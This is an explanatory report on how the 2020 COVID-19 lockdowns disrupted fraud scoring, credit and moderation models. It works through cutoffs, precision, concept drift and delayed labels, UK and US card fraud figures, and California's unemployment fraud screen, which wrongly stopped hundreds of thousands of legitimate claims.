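# How the 2020 pandemic disrupted fraud, credit and content moderation models

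## Scores, cutoffs and human review, and the events of March 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments across much of the world closed shops, schools and offices to slow the spread of COVID-19. Banks, benefit agencies and online platforms were already using statistical models to sort enormous numbers of payments, loan applications, claims and posts. Their developers had fitted these models to records from ordinary years. Within weeks of the closures, people were shopping, borrowing and working in ways that rarely appeared in those records. Press coverage soon included claims that the models had stopped working, though practitioners disagreed about this even then. In the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, a digest of one such article, the consultancy Pactera Edge said that "automation is in tailspin", while other firms described systems that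 were just about holding up with some manual correction.

Judging who was right requires some knowledge of how these systems make decisions and how long it takes to discover mistakes.

### How a scored decision works

A model takes in facts about a case, such as the size of a payment, the shop and the time since the card's last use, and returns a score: a number meant to rise with the chance that the case is bad. Bad means fraud for a payment, default for a loan and a rule violation for a video. The score settles nothing by itself. The firm also has to choose a cutoff, the score at which its system acts, and in fraud work it usually chooses two. In the notation of Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, with S for the score, λL for the lower cutoff and λH for the upper one, the rule is:

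- approve if S ≤ λL
- review if λL < S < λH
- block if S ≥ λH

Cases in the middle band go to a review queue, where people decide each one. The payment company Stripe, for example, scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those at 75 or above. It allows payments scoring 65 to 74, but merchants on some plans can send them to a review queue. These defaults come from Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* and are today's settings, not those of 2020.

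With consumer credit scores, by contrast, a higher number means lower risk. FICO scores, the best known in the United States, range from 300 to 850. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the card lending manual for US bank examiners, describes them as ranking consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. Lenders call this rank ordering. Each bank then sets its own cutoff according to how much risk it will accept. Some banks combine two scores and treat applicants who pass one cutoff but fail the other as a grey area.

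The best cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs a firm C (the lost sale, perhaps the customer) and a fraud that slips through costs it L. If the score is a true probability p of fraud, blocking is cheaper when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L). With C at 10 dollars and L at 90, the firm should block payments that score 10% and above. This rule depends on calibration, meaning agreement between the predicted rate of an outcome and the actual rate. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by staff at the travel site Booking.com, describes calibration as hard to maintain when the fraud rate changes quickly. If only 2% of payments with a score of 10% turn out to be fraudulent, the firm loses more by blocking them than it would by accepting them.

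Real systems combine the model with other checks. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe the five layers of a card fraud system, based on the one their industrial partner ran. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card within milliseconds. Hand-written rules then deny requests that look clearly fraudulent. All other payments go through, and more hand-written rules and a statistical model then score them against the cardholder's habits. A purchase on a different continent less than an hour after the last one might get a score of 0.95. The riskiest payments trigger alerts, and investigators call the cardholders to ask about them.

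In their formal model of this system, the review queue consists of the k riskiest payments of the day, where k is the number that the investigators have time to check. The cutoff for review is therefore not fixed but depends on the size of the staff. The firm adds the investigators' verdicts to the training data and typically retrains the model at the end of each day, so the queue is both a safety check and a source of new evidence. Large platforms use much the same arrangement for posts and videos, automatically removing those with the highest scores and sending the doubtful cases below them to human moderators.

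### Precision, and what it does to the queue

The usual measure of how well a system spends its reviewers' time, or its customers' patience, is precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

A true positive is a flagged case that really is bad, and a false positive is a legitimate payment, claim, borrower or post that the system flags. For a queue of k alerts, precision is the number of true positives divided by k. It doesn't count frauds the system never flagged, and firms often accept many of them. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, explain that a module which blocks payments in real time favours precision over catching every fraud, because blocking a genuine customer is a nuisance to everyone. This leaves much of the fraud for investigators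 to find afterwards.

Because fraud is rare, precision is very sensitive to the behaviour of honest people. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the genuine payments. This produces 800 true positives and 9,990 false ones, a precision of about 7%. If honest customers start behaving oddly and the model flags 2% of genuine payments, it still catches 800 frauds, but the false positives rise to 19,980 and precision falls below 4%. The number of alerts also nearly doubles, while the investigators have no more hours to review them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators who meet too many false alarms may start to ignore further alerts.

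### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statisticians describe such changes with two quantities, P(x) and P(y|x), where x is the model's inputs and y is the outcome it predicts. P(x) is how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|x) is how often the outcome occurs given that input. Their product, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), describes the whole stream of cases.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. If a lender suddenly receives many more applications from waiters, but waiters with a given income and history default as often as before, each score is still right. The mix of scores changes, though, and the review queue for the middle band may grow much longer. The scores can still be inaccurate if the earlier records held so few waiters that the model's scores for them were never more than guesses.

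Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the same input. Suppose that in a normal month 10,000 cards make their first online purchase after years of use only in shops, and 100 of those purchases are fraudulent. A first online purchase then carries a 1% risk. If the shops close and 50,000 cards do the same thing, still with 100 frauds among them, the risk is 0.2%, and a model fitted to the earlier months overstates it fivefold. The fraudsters behaved as before, but honest customers adopted a habit that had been typical of thieves, which changed both P(x) and P(y|x). Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning under Concept Drift* that the two kinds of change occur together in many real applications. In an essay from the pandemic, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed to forecasts of COVID deaths. Government measures changed how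 many people fell ill, and they also changed the data used in the forecasts by affecting how many tests were available and who got one.

Writers use these terms differently. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). *One or Two Things We Know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some writers prefer "data drift" for a change in P(x). In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, a Bank of England article, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) speak of data drift when "the underlying data" change and concept drift when their "statistical properties" do, which is less precise than the definitions in symbols. Tax and colleagues reserve "real concept drift" for a change in P(y|x). This narrow usage is helpful in practice because a firm facing covariate shift can keep learning from its old outcomes, perhaps giving more weight to customers who resemble its new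 ones, whereas under concept drift the old outcomes are misleading and the firm needs new ones.

Tax and colleagues also distinguish adversarial drift, in which fraudsters change their methods to evade detection, from natural drift in the behavior of genuine users, and they name COVID-19 as a possible cause of natural drift. The distinction matters because flagging unusual activity works tolerably when fraudsters are the ones changing their behavior, but overwhelms investigators with false positives when everyone is.

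### Why the outcomes come late

New outcomes take time to arrive. Nguyen and colleagues measured the delay in a working card fraud system, from the first fraud on a card until the card was blocked. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Some cardholders took weeks to report frauds that no system had suspected. The slowest evidence comes through chargebacks, in which the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. Visa allows 120 calendar days for a fraud dispute, according to *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, a table from the software vendor ServiceNow. If that period starts on the day of payment, a fraud of 23 March 2020 could produce a dispute as late as 21 July. Firms do not usually wait that long. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system that counts every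 undisputed payment as genuine after a set period, for example a month, and trains on it.

Loan outcomes take even longer to appear. A borrower who misses a payment due on 1 April is 90 days behind, a common threshold for serious delinquency, only at the end of June. A score that predicts repayment trouble over 24 months cannot be fully checked for two years, so any such model in use in March 2020 had learned from people scored in March 2018 or earlier.

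When a system blocks a payment, nobody disputes it, so the firm cannot confirm its suspicion. This makes false positives particularly hard to count. Tax and colleagues describe the standard remedy, a control group of payments that the firm approves whatever their score, and its drawback, that the firm knowingly lets some fraud through. Without such a group, or some customers who complain, a firm can block far too many people and see little sign of it in its data.

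In the meantime, a firm can judge its model only in part by watching the inputs. A sudden change in P(x) is visible at once and is a reason to worry, but it does not show whether P(y|x) has changed as well. Deng gives a short proof of this limit. Suppose none of the payments a system approved today has a confirmed outcome yet. Whether all of them are genuine or all are fraudulent, the records up to today are identical. The error rate is zero in the first case and 100% in the second, so no calculation on those records can guarantee that the rate is low. The firm has to add an assumption, such as a cap on how fast the error rate can drift after the last sample of audited cases. Past experience supports such a cap in an ordinary month, but in March 2020 there was very little experience to go on.

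### The spring of 2020

Behaviour began to change before most of the legal restrictions took effect. According to the Benton Institute's digest, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week at the end of February to fill the top ten Amazon searches in several countries. Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country on 9 March. The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, Spain declared a state of alarm on 14 March, and France confined people to their homes from 17 March. California issued its stay-at-home order on 19 March, and the United Kingdom followed on 23 March. With most shops shut, much of the remaining spending moved to websites and the telephone.

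Offices emptied in the same fortnight. On 16 March the British government asked people to work from home where they could, and around that date YouTube and Facebook announced that they would rely more on automated moderation while their reviewers stayed away from the office. Call centres, fraud teams and benefit offices also had to reorganise, often while enquiries were rising.

Relief measures came almost as fast. On 17 March the British government announced state-backed business loans and three-month payment holidays (agreed pauses in repayment) for mortgage borrowers. On 20 March it announced a scheme to pay most of furloughed workers' wages. In the United States, President Trump signed the CARES Act on 27 March. The act added 600 dollars a week to unemployment benefits, extended them to the self-employed, created forgivable loans for small businesses, and set a rule for how lenders should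 report borrowers with payment relief to the credit bureaus. The small business loans opened on 3 April. Britain's Bounce Back Loans, which carried a full government guarantee and required no check on the borrower's creditworthiness, opened on 4 May.

Italy's national lockdown began less than three weeks before the CARES Act. That is shorter than the month card systems allow for disputes, and far shorter than the time a loan takes to go bad.

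These events affected the models in three ways. Inputs changed most clearly in card fraud, where shop closures altered ordinary customers' payments almost overnight. Outcomes changed most clearly in consumer credit. Borrowers on payment holidays could stop paying without going into arrears, so missed payments, which credit models predict, no longer identified the same people. Emergency benefits and relief loans combined both problems, and because the programmes were new, there were no past cases for models to learn from.

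The loss of reviewers was clearest in content moderation. A platform without its moderators could leave up content with scores in the uncertain middle range, hold it for later review, or lower the cutoff for automatic removal and accept more false positives. In each case, it also had fewer human decisions to check the model against.

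## Card fraud models after spending moved online

The closures affected card payments before any other kind of scored decision, because people pay for things every day but borrow only occasionally. Card fraud models score a payment largely by how much it differs from the cardholder's usual spending, and in late March 2020 millions of honest cardholders changed how they spent.

### How a payment becomes a score

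A payment request includes the amount, the time, the country, a code for the merchant's line of business, and whether the customer used a chip, a contactless tap or a website. The system compares the payment with the card's profile, a stored summary of its earlier payments. Jaime Ferreira, a vice president at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software to banks, described the main comparison in a blog post about three months into the crisis. The software compares a card's average spending over six or eight weeks with its spending in the past week or on a single day. Thieves want to spend quickly, before the owner reports the card, so a stolen card tends to show a short spike in spending.

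Take an invented cardholder who has for years spent about £200 a week in shops near her home and £20 a week online. On a Tuesday afternoon in April 2020 she orders £100 of garden tools from a website she has never used. The system can compare at least five things:

- **Amount:** £100 is five times her usual weekly spending online.
- **Merchant type:** she has never paid a garden supplier with this card.
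- **Place:** there is no payment terminal, so the check for a card used in two distant places within an hour has nothing to work on. The system may fall back on the location of her device or the delivery address.
- **Hour:** her earlier online orders came in the evening.
- **Speed:** this is her third order in twenty minutes, because two other sites had sold out.

Each comparison produces a number, and the model combines these numbers (hundreds in Feedzai's case) into one score. Some inputs are unrelated to her own history, such as the fraud record of gambling sites or of late-night cash withdrawals. The developers set the weights by fitting the model to past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. After she pays, the system adds the payment to her profile, which slightly changes the baseline for the next comparison.

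A single unusual feature rarely decides a transaction's fraud score. Ferreira gives the example of a man who usually spends 500 dollars a week and suddenly spends 1,000, perhaps only because his dishwasher broke. Alerts come when the extra spending coincides with several similar payments in quick succession, a merchant with a bad fraud record and an hour when he is normally asleep. Lockdown caused trouble mainly because an honest customer's spending could be unusual in four or five ways at once.

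### What changed in ordinary spending

Online purchases made up 20.0% of British retail spending in February 2020, according to the ONS, the national statistics office. Their share rose to 30.7% in April, compared with 19.1% a year earlier, and to 33.3% in May. The ONS estimated that the value of online retail sales rose by 46.1% over the whole year, while the total quantity of goods sold fell by 1.9%.

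In-person card payments in the US fell by 11.7 billion between 2019 and 2020, while remote ones, which include website purchases, telephone orders and regular bills, rose by 8.7 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Noncash Payments for 2019 and 2020*. Remote payments made up 31.6% of card payments in the first quarter of 2020 and 40.1% in the second. Their share fell to 35.5% over the summer and rose to 37.7% at the end of the year, so a model that had adjusted to the spring had to handle a partial return to earlier spending habits within months.

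These are large changes for payment statistics, but much stayed the same. The number of remote payments grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Quarterly Payments Data for 2020 Reflect Pandemic's Early Impact* (2022), so the net addition was only about 15% of remote payments in the second quarter. The true amount of new behaviour was larger, because people cancelled flights and hotels while they started buying groceries online, and the net figure subtracts the lost payments from the new ones.

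Some inputs moved in a direction that does not raise suspicion. The average remote payment fell from 96 dollars to 86. The Federal Reserve calculated that adding 8.7 billion new payments averaging 41 dollars to the old ones would produce this drop, and 41 dollars is almost exactly the size of an average payment in a shop. People were buying everyday things remotely instead of in shops. When they did go to shops, they probably made fewer trips and bought more on each. British customers could also make larger payments without a PIN, because the industry raised the contactless limit from £30 to £45 in April.

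The mix of merchants changed a great deal. British clothing sales halved between March and April, while online sales of food and household goods each rose by more than 70% over the year. Location became, if anything, more useful to the models, because few honest customers were abroad and a payment at a foreign terminal was a stronger sign of theft than before. Working from home probably changed the time of day people made purchases, and shortages probably led people to try several shops in a row, but the official statistics do not record either.

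### Card fraud in 2020 against 2019

Card fraud did not surge. In its annual review, UK Finance's *Fraud* (2021), the British banking trade body put losses on UK-issued cards at £574.2 million in 2020, 7% less than in 2019, while the number of cases rose by 3%. The mix changed much more than the total:

| UK-issued cards, 2020 against 2019 | Losses | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| All card fraud | −7% | +3% |
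| Remote purchases | −4% | +12% |
| Lost and stolen cards | −17% | −30% |
| Counterfeit cards | −32% | −20% |

Thieves lost much of their opportunity to commit card fraud in shops and at cash machines. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that, for cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area (the EU and a few neighbours), fraud with the card present fell by 27.7% in 2020. Total fraud on these cards fell by 7.7% and total spending by 6.9%, so the share of spending lost to fraud stayed at about 3.6 cents in every 100 euros, the same as in 2019 (ECB, 2021).

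Online fraud against UK retailers rose by an estimated 9% while online retail sales rose by 46.1%. If both figures covered the same purchases, fraud per pound spent online would have fallen by about a quarter. They don't quite match, because retail sales exclude travel and tickets, which had almost vanished, but a fall is still plausible. The figures therefore suggest a helpful sort of concept drift, in which a model fitted to 2019 data would have overstated the risk of an ordinary online order.

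UK Finance's estimates suggest that card companies caught at least as large a share of attempted card fraud, by value, in 2020 as in 2019. They stopped £983 million in 2020, or £6.31 of every £10 attempted. UK Finance reports that the amount stopped was 2% lower than in 2019, which puts the 2019 figure at about £6.18 of every £10. These are the banks' own estimates, and an annual total could hide a worse April. New security rules also make the two years harder to compare, because British and European firms were phasing in a second check, such as a one-time passcode, for riskier online payments.

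The average loss per remote purchase case also fell, from about £218 to £187. UK Finance takes this as a sign that banks were stopping each fraud sooner, but thieves could equally have been buying cheaper things online, as other shoppers were.

None of these numbers includes false positives, so steady losses could also mean that banks were refusing far more honest customers.

### When alerts more than double

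To see how quickly this can happen, suppose a firm handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its cutoff catches 700 of them. This fraud rate is about four times the one the ECB reports for 2020 by number of payments, so the model looks better here than it would in practice.

In an ordinary month the firm flags 0.2% of the 999,000 genuine payments, or 1,998. The model also catches 700 frauds, which makes 2,698 alerts and a precision of 700 / 2,698, or 26%. After the shops close, the firm flags 0.6% of genuine payments, or 5,994. The model still catches 700 frauds, but alerts rise to 6,694 and precision falls to 10.5%, even though 99.4% of genuine payments are still not flagged.

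The firm's investigators can review 3,000 alerts a day. That left them some slack before and now covers less than half the queue. Take the same costs as before, 90 dollars for a fraud that goes through and 10 for refusing a genuine payment, and suppose that reviewers always decide correctly and in time to stop the payment. For the second option below, suppose also that 500 of the 700 frauds lie among the 3,000 highest scores. Leaving out the existing team's wages, the daily cost is:

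| What the firm does with 6,694 alerts | Frauds stopped | Genuine payments refused | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews 3,000 at random, approves the rest | 314 | 0 | $61,740 |
| Reviews the 3,000 highest scores, approves the rest | 500 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Refuses them all automatically | 700 | 5,994 | $86,940 |
| Hires enough people to review them all | 700 | 0 | $27,000 plus 3,694 extra reviews |

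Automatically refusing every payment that triggers an alert now saves the firm only about 3,000 dollars compared with ignoring the alerts. Ignoring them would let all 1,000 frauds through and lose 90,000 dollars. Before the shock, automatic refusal saved 43,000 dollars. With these costs, a refusal saves money only when the chance of fraud is above 10%, and precision has dropped almost to that level.

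Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first, which amounts to raising the cutoff, is much better than picking alerts at random, provided the scores still rank payments by fraud risk. If lockdown pushed honest customers into the top scores, the first 3,000 alerts would contain fewer than 500 frauds, and the advantage would shrink. The firm should approve the 3,694 flagged payments that nobody reviews, since 200 of them (5.4%) are fraudulent. Hiring more reviewers is worthwhile if an extra review costs less than about 4.90 dollars, though a bank could hardly train new investigators in an office in April 2020.

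The firm could also send the customer a passcode to confirm the payment. Most honest customers will type it in, although some will give up. But according to UK Finance, criminals had become good at tricking people into reading their passcodes out.

### What regulators allowed

A firm can also leave the extra alerts for later. Regulators' 2020 statements on this mostly concerned the systems banks use to monitor accounts for money laundering. These systems produce alerts in much the same way as card fraud models, but an investigator usually reviews the alerts after the money has moved, and the result is a report to the authorities.

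The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, told firms on 6 May 2020 in *Financial crime systems and controls during coronavirus situation* not to deal with staffing problems by accepting more risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary in *Financial institutions general regulatory news, 11 May 2020* (2020), firms should not change or switch off monitoring triggers or thresholds solely to reduce the number of alerts. Ropes & Gray's *FCA Sets Out Expectations on Firms' Financial Crime Systems and Controls* reported that the FCA would regard some delay in reviewing alerts as reasonable if the firm used risk to decide which reviews could wait and had a clear plan to return to normal. A commentary in the National Law Review, *Responding to Financial Crime Risks During COVID-19*, concluded that a reasonable delay was preferable to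 altered thresholds.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued notices on 16 March and 3 April 2020 telling banks to keep meeting their obligations and following their risk-based approach. It acknowledged that the pandemic could make filing deadlines hard to meet and asked banks that expected delays to contact it. US banks normally have 30 days to file a report after detecting suspicious activity.

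One sensible reason to prefer a backlog to a higher threshold is that someone can still investigate a late alert in July, whereas a payment that never triggers an alert will probably never be noticed. But a backlog can take a long time to clear. With the invented figures above, twenty working days of lockdown would leave 73,880 alerts unreviewed. If alerts then dropped straight back to 2,698 a day, the team would have 302 reviews a day to spare and would need about 245 working days to catch up. A "clear plan" therefore meant finding more reviewers or a defensible way to close alerts in bulk.

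The FCA's tolerance of delay would have been little use for card payments, because a thief keeps spending until the bank acts on the alert. The bank mostly pays for that itself, since British card companies refund customers in more than 98% of cases. Where to set a card fraud cutoff is therefore largely a commercial choice.

Bankers did not expect regulators to be very lenient about their models. Richard Snookes, a compliance officer at Sberbank, told WatersTechnology for *Banks Race to Adapt AML Systems for the Coronavirus Age* that he would struggle to persuade the FCA that Covid-19 had stopped him validating a new risk model.

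### Swamped, or hardly affected

Did alert queues really grow like this in 2020? Two accounts circulated that spring, and they are hard to reconcile.

Chartis Research, a firm that covers risk technology, wrote in *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* that detection systems were "swamped with false positives". It added that banks had fewer staff at work, so investigations were fewer and slower, and fraudsters could hide among the false alarms. The trade publication Risk.net wrote in *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* that banks were reporting a sharp rise in fraud and that detection systems were struggling to cope.

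This evidence is weaker than it looks because Chartis and Risk.net belong to the same publisher, Infopro Digital, and their pieces share an almost identical sentence about systems that rely on past patterns of behaviour. They should probably count as one report. Chartis labels its article as opinion and gives no false positive rate from before or after spending moved online. It claims that transaction volumes in most retail sectors rose by 74% in March, but the ONS recorded a 34.9% fall in British clothing sales that month, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to online payments. The law firm Clifford Chance was more careful in *Financial crime compliance in unprecedented times* (2020). It warned clients in April that changed behaviour may increase false positives and advised firms to check whether they had enough people to review alerts.

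The opposing account comes from companies that sell the systems. For *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*, Will Douglas Heaven interviewed David Excell, the founder of Featurespace, a British firm whose software detects card fraud. MIT Technology Review published the article on 11 May 2020, according to a summary by the research organisation FinRegLab. Excell said the models had not suffered much. People were still buying from Amazon and paying for Netflix, and they were making fewer of the purchases that tend to look suspicious, such as expensive items or those made in unfamiliar places. He called it "a contraction of their old habits". Featurespace's engineers had stepped in only to allow for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, which are mid-priced and out of character for most buyers. The Batch, an AI newsletter, later reported that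 Featurespace had "revamped" its models, which overstates what Excell said.

Ferreira went further, writing that Feedzai's models needed no adjustment or new thresholds because customers were making fewer payments, but of kinds the models had already learned. He said larger grocery bills caused no trouble because some households had always had them, and the training data included peaks such as Black Friday. He added that nearly all payments are genuine, so a model tends to give low fraud scores even to payments at types of merchant missing from its training data. He would have worried more about missed fraud than about false alarms.

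Feedzai's evidence consists of its own charts, which are loosely described. Ferreira reports that payments fell steeply, that the number of alerts stayed very stable and that alert rates stayed flat. If "rate" means alerts per payment, these can't all be true. For example, if payments had fallen by 30% with the number of alerts unchanged, alerts per payment would have risen by 43%. Such a rise could still have been the right result, because he also reports that the amount of fraud did not fall.

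Excell's argument has some independent support. The Federal Reserve's figures show that the extra remote payments were mostly small and everyday. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another vendor, sponsored UK Finance's report and wrote in its foreword that attack rates fell in the second half of 2020. It suspected that fraudsters had moved on to new credit lines and relief programmes. Both accounts may be right about different customers. Someone with a long record of online shopping and a steady salary would mostly have spent less, as Excell described. A seventy-year-old ordering groceries online for the first time would have changed merchant, channel and spending pattern at once. Which kind of customer dominated depended on the bank, and vendors had an incentive to emphasise the first.

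The false-decline rate, meaning the share of genuine payments refused, would show whether card fraud models blocked more legitimate purchases after spending moved online, if it were measured before and after March 2020. Chartis, Risk.net, Featurespace and Feedzai did not give this comparison. UK Finance and ECB fraud statistics can't provide it because they count frauds.

A firm could have measured the precision of its alerts cheaply with a control group like the one Tax and colleagues describe. Suppose the invented firm automatically refuses all 6,694 daily alerts except a random 1%, and its investigators call those customers afterwards. It would let through 67 payments a day. About 7 would be fraudulent, losing the firm 630 dollars, and the other 60 would be genuine sales worth 600 dollars. Within a week it would have some 470 outcomes, easily enough to tell a precision of 26% from one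 of 10%.

### Repairs

The most natural repair is to shorten the memory of the customer's profile. Return to the woman with the garden tools, and suppose that after lockdown she spends £100 a week online instead of £20, and goes on doing so. Her system divides the latest week's online spending by the weekly average over a number of weeks before it:

| Week after the change | Ratio with an eight-week memory | Ratio with a two-week memory |
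|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If a ratio above 3 counts as suspicious, the longer memory makes her look suspicious for two weeks and the shorter one for only the first, when the queues were at their worst. A short memory is also easier for a patient thief to fool, since two weeks of moderate spending on a stolen card will make that spending look normal. It also discards useful history. England went into a second lockdown in November 2020 and a third in January 2021, and the ONS (2021) found that online spending rose more in response to the fall in shop spending than it had in the first lockdown. A profile that still included spending from spring 2020 would have contained an earlier example of this shift.

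Another approach uses the behaviour of other customers. FICO's *How to Track Customer Changes in the Pandemic with AI*, a vendor's account from late 2020, describes profiles that treat each customer as a mixture of a limited number of typical patterns of behaviour. Each payment shifts the mixture, so someone who starts buying groceries online looks less anomalous and more like the many people who already did so. In principle, this helps in the first week, because the pattern existed before the customer adopted it. Ferreira's remark about households with large grocery bills relies on the same idea, though he also lists it as a strength of Feedzai's models that they rely on individual rather than group behaviour. FICO published no figures on how much the method reduced false positives.

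Retraining changes the model rather than its inputs. The firm refits the model on newer payments, or gives newer payments more weight, for instance by halving a payment's weight for every 30 days of its age, so that one from 90 days ago counts for an eighth. The remedy in Chartis's article was to retrain faster and more often. But the newest data have the worst labels, because of the delays that Nguyen and colleagues measured. If a firm retrains each morning on the previous day's payments, most of the frauds on newly stolen cards are still labelled as genuine purchases. If recent days also have heavy weight, the model partly learns to treat the new kinds of fraud as safe.

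Chartis also recommended adding unsupervised models, which look for payments unlike the rest without using fraud labels, and so avoid the wait for those labels. But a model built to find unusual behaviour seems a poor way to reduce false positives when unusual behaviour was widespread, unless the firm updates its baseline of normal behaviour very often.

The remaining option is to write rules by hand, which is crude but fast. Featurespace's adjustment for power tools relied on somebody knowing that people stuck at home were doing up their gardens, so it did not have to wait for labels. A bank might, for example, stop treating a first purchase from a garden centre as suspicious when the goods go to the cardholder's home address. Such a rule works from the day it is written, but it needs an expiry date because fraudsters can exploit it and the reason for it will pass.

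Whichever repair a firm chooses, it still has to decide when to let the system approve or refuse payments without review again. Deng's method combines a recent audit with an upper limit on how fast errors can have grown since, so the firm can work out how long to rely on the audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit finds that 0.05% of approved payments are fraudulent, that the firm will tolerate 0.20%, and that it believes the rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. It can then rely on the audit for 15 days. In the week of 23 March 2020, a careful firm might have assumed that the rate could rise ten times as fast, which would have shortened that period to a day and a half.

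## Fraud screening of emergency benefits and relief loans

The agencies and lenders that handed out emergency money had no past claims to learn from because the programmes were new, whereas a bank screening card payments in April 2020 had years of records on its customers. Applications rose many times over within weeks, and governments relaxed their checks to pay quickly, just as organised fraudsters arrived. Many places had no working fraud model for the pandemic to disrupt. The problems came from missing or suspended checks and, in California, from a very large fraud screen that the state added late and hastily. California's case is unusually well documented because the legislature's budget analysts and the State Auditor both investigated it.

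### Thirteen times the claims

The Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits in California, received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as in April 2019, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). The department's computers compare each claimant's details with Social Security and driving licence records, and the claimed wages with what employers have reported. When something doesn't match, staff take over and ask for documents. About 40% of claims went to staff, according to the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), which notes that a middle initial in place of a full middle name can be enough to cause a mismatch.

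Staff could process about 2,000 of these claims a day when the pandemic began. They received an average of 24,000 a day from May to July, and the backlog peaked in September at 1.7 million, or 850 days of work at the original pace. People in the backlog waited at least three weeks and often several months, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Assessing Proposals to Address Unemployment Insurance Fraud* (2022).

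A "strike team" that the governor appointed in July 2020 found that staff uncovered only one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review, a precision (the share of flagged claims that are actually fraudulent) of 0.2%. The real figure may have been higher, because the count may leave out fraudsters who never responded to a request for documents.

Thieves preferred Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the new federal programme for the self-employed. Its claims lacked the department's two best sources of evidence, payroll records and a former employer who could dispute the claim. The programme also paid arrears back to the week the claimant had lost work, so a first payment could be worth several thousand dollars. The State Auditor describes a claim filed on 3 August 2020 for work supposedly lost on 2 February. The department paid almost $22,000 on it, then failed to confirm the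 claimant's identity.

Some of the fraud was detectable without a model. More than 1,700 claims listed the same address, and about 45,000 claimants, who received about $810 million, had details that matched those of prisoners. By 2016, 35 states were comparing claims with state prison records, but California was not. Until late July 2020, the department relied on two employees to read daily reports of suspicious claims and stop the payments manually. The reports listed more than 1,000 claims on each day the auditors sampled.

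To pay faster, the department had also released money from April to August on claims with unresolved identity checks, mistakenly believing that other controls would catch the doubtful ones. It later confirmed the claimant's identity on about 93,000 of these claims, and those claimants received $490 million earlier than they otherwise would have. Almost 77,000 claims never passed the check, and the department paid more than $1 billion on them. It paid only arrears on most of these, because other controls did stop the later weekly payments.

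In September the department stopped paying arrears automatically, and claims under the federal programme fell steeply. The timing is consistent with a link, but the State Auditor could not establish that the change caused the fall. In October the department added ID.me, an online service that compares a photograph or video of the claimant with an identity document. New claims under the federal programme continued to fall.

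### The December 2020 screen

By then people had filed nearly 10 million claims without going through ID.me. In December the department hired Pondera, a fraud detection business owned by Thomson Reuters, to give each claim a fraud score. EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* describes a tool that applies rules to the department's data and outside sources, looking for signs such as several claimants sharing a home, internet or email address. There were probably few confirmed outcomes to test those rules against for claims under the new federal programme.

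The screen flagged 3.5 million claims, according to a state task force announcement in TPG Online Daily. The department had already disqualified about 1.9 million of them, and on 26 December it stopped payment on 1.4 million more. It told 1.1 million claimants to prove their identity through ID.me or lose their claims, but had not warned them before stopping payment.

The Legislative Analyst counted at least 600,000 legitimate claims among the 1.1 million, so the screen wrongly stopped at least 55% of them. Those 600,000 were at least 43% of all 1.4 million suspended claims. The screen examined at most 10 million genuine claims, so it stopped at least 6% of them, ten times the higher of the two false positive rates in the invented card example.

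The privacy group EPIC (2024), in a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, took these figures to mean that the tool was 46% accurate. That reading counts everyone who failed to verify as a thief. The department's tally of 18 February 2021, in the Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, suggests how doubtful this is:

| Outcome by 18 February 2021 | Claims |
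|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

An unopened email could mean that a thief had abandoned a stolen identity, or that a legitimate claimant had gone back to work in November. Precision, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, could therefore have been between about 6% and 45%. The lower figure counts only the fraud known or suspected that February.

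The Legislative Analyst says legitimate claimants took "several weeks" to restore their payments and received nothing in the meantime. By the February tally, 54 days after the stop, 409,000 people had verified, and nearly 200,000 more did so later. Some of the later group had probably already used up their benefits and had no reason to hurry. If 600,000 people each waited four weeks for the average regular benefit of $330 a week, late payments would total about $790 million.

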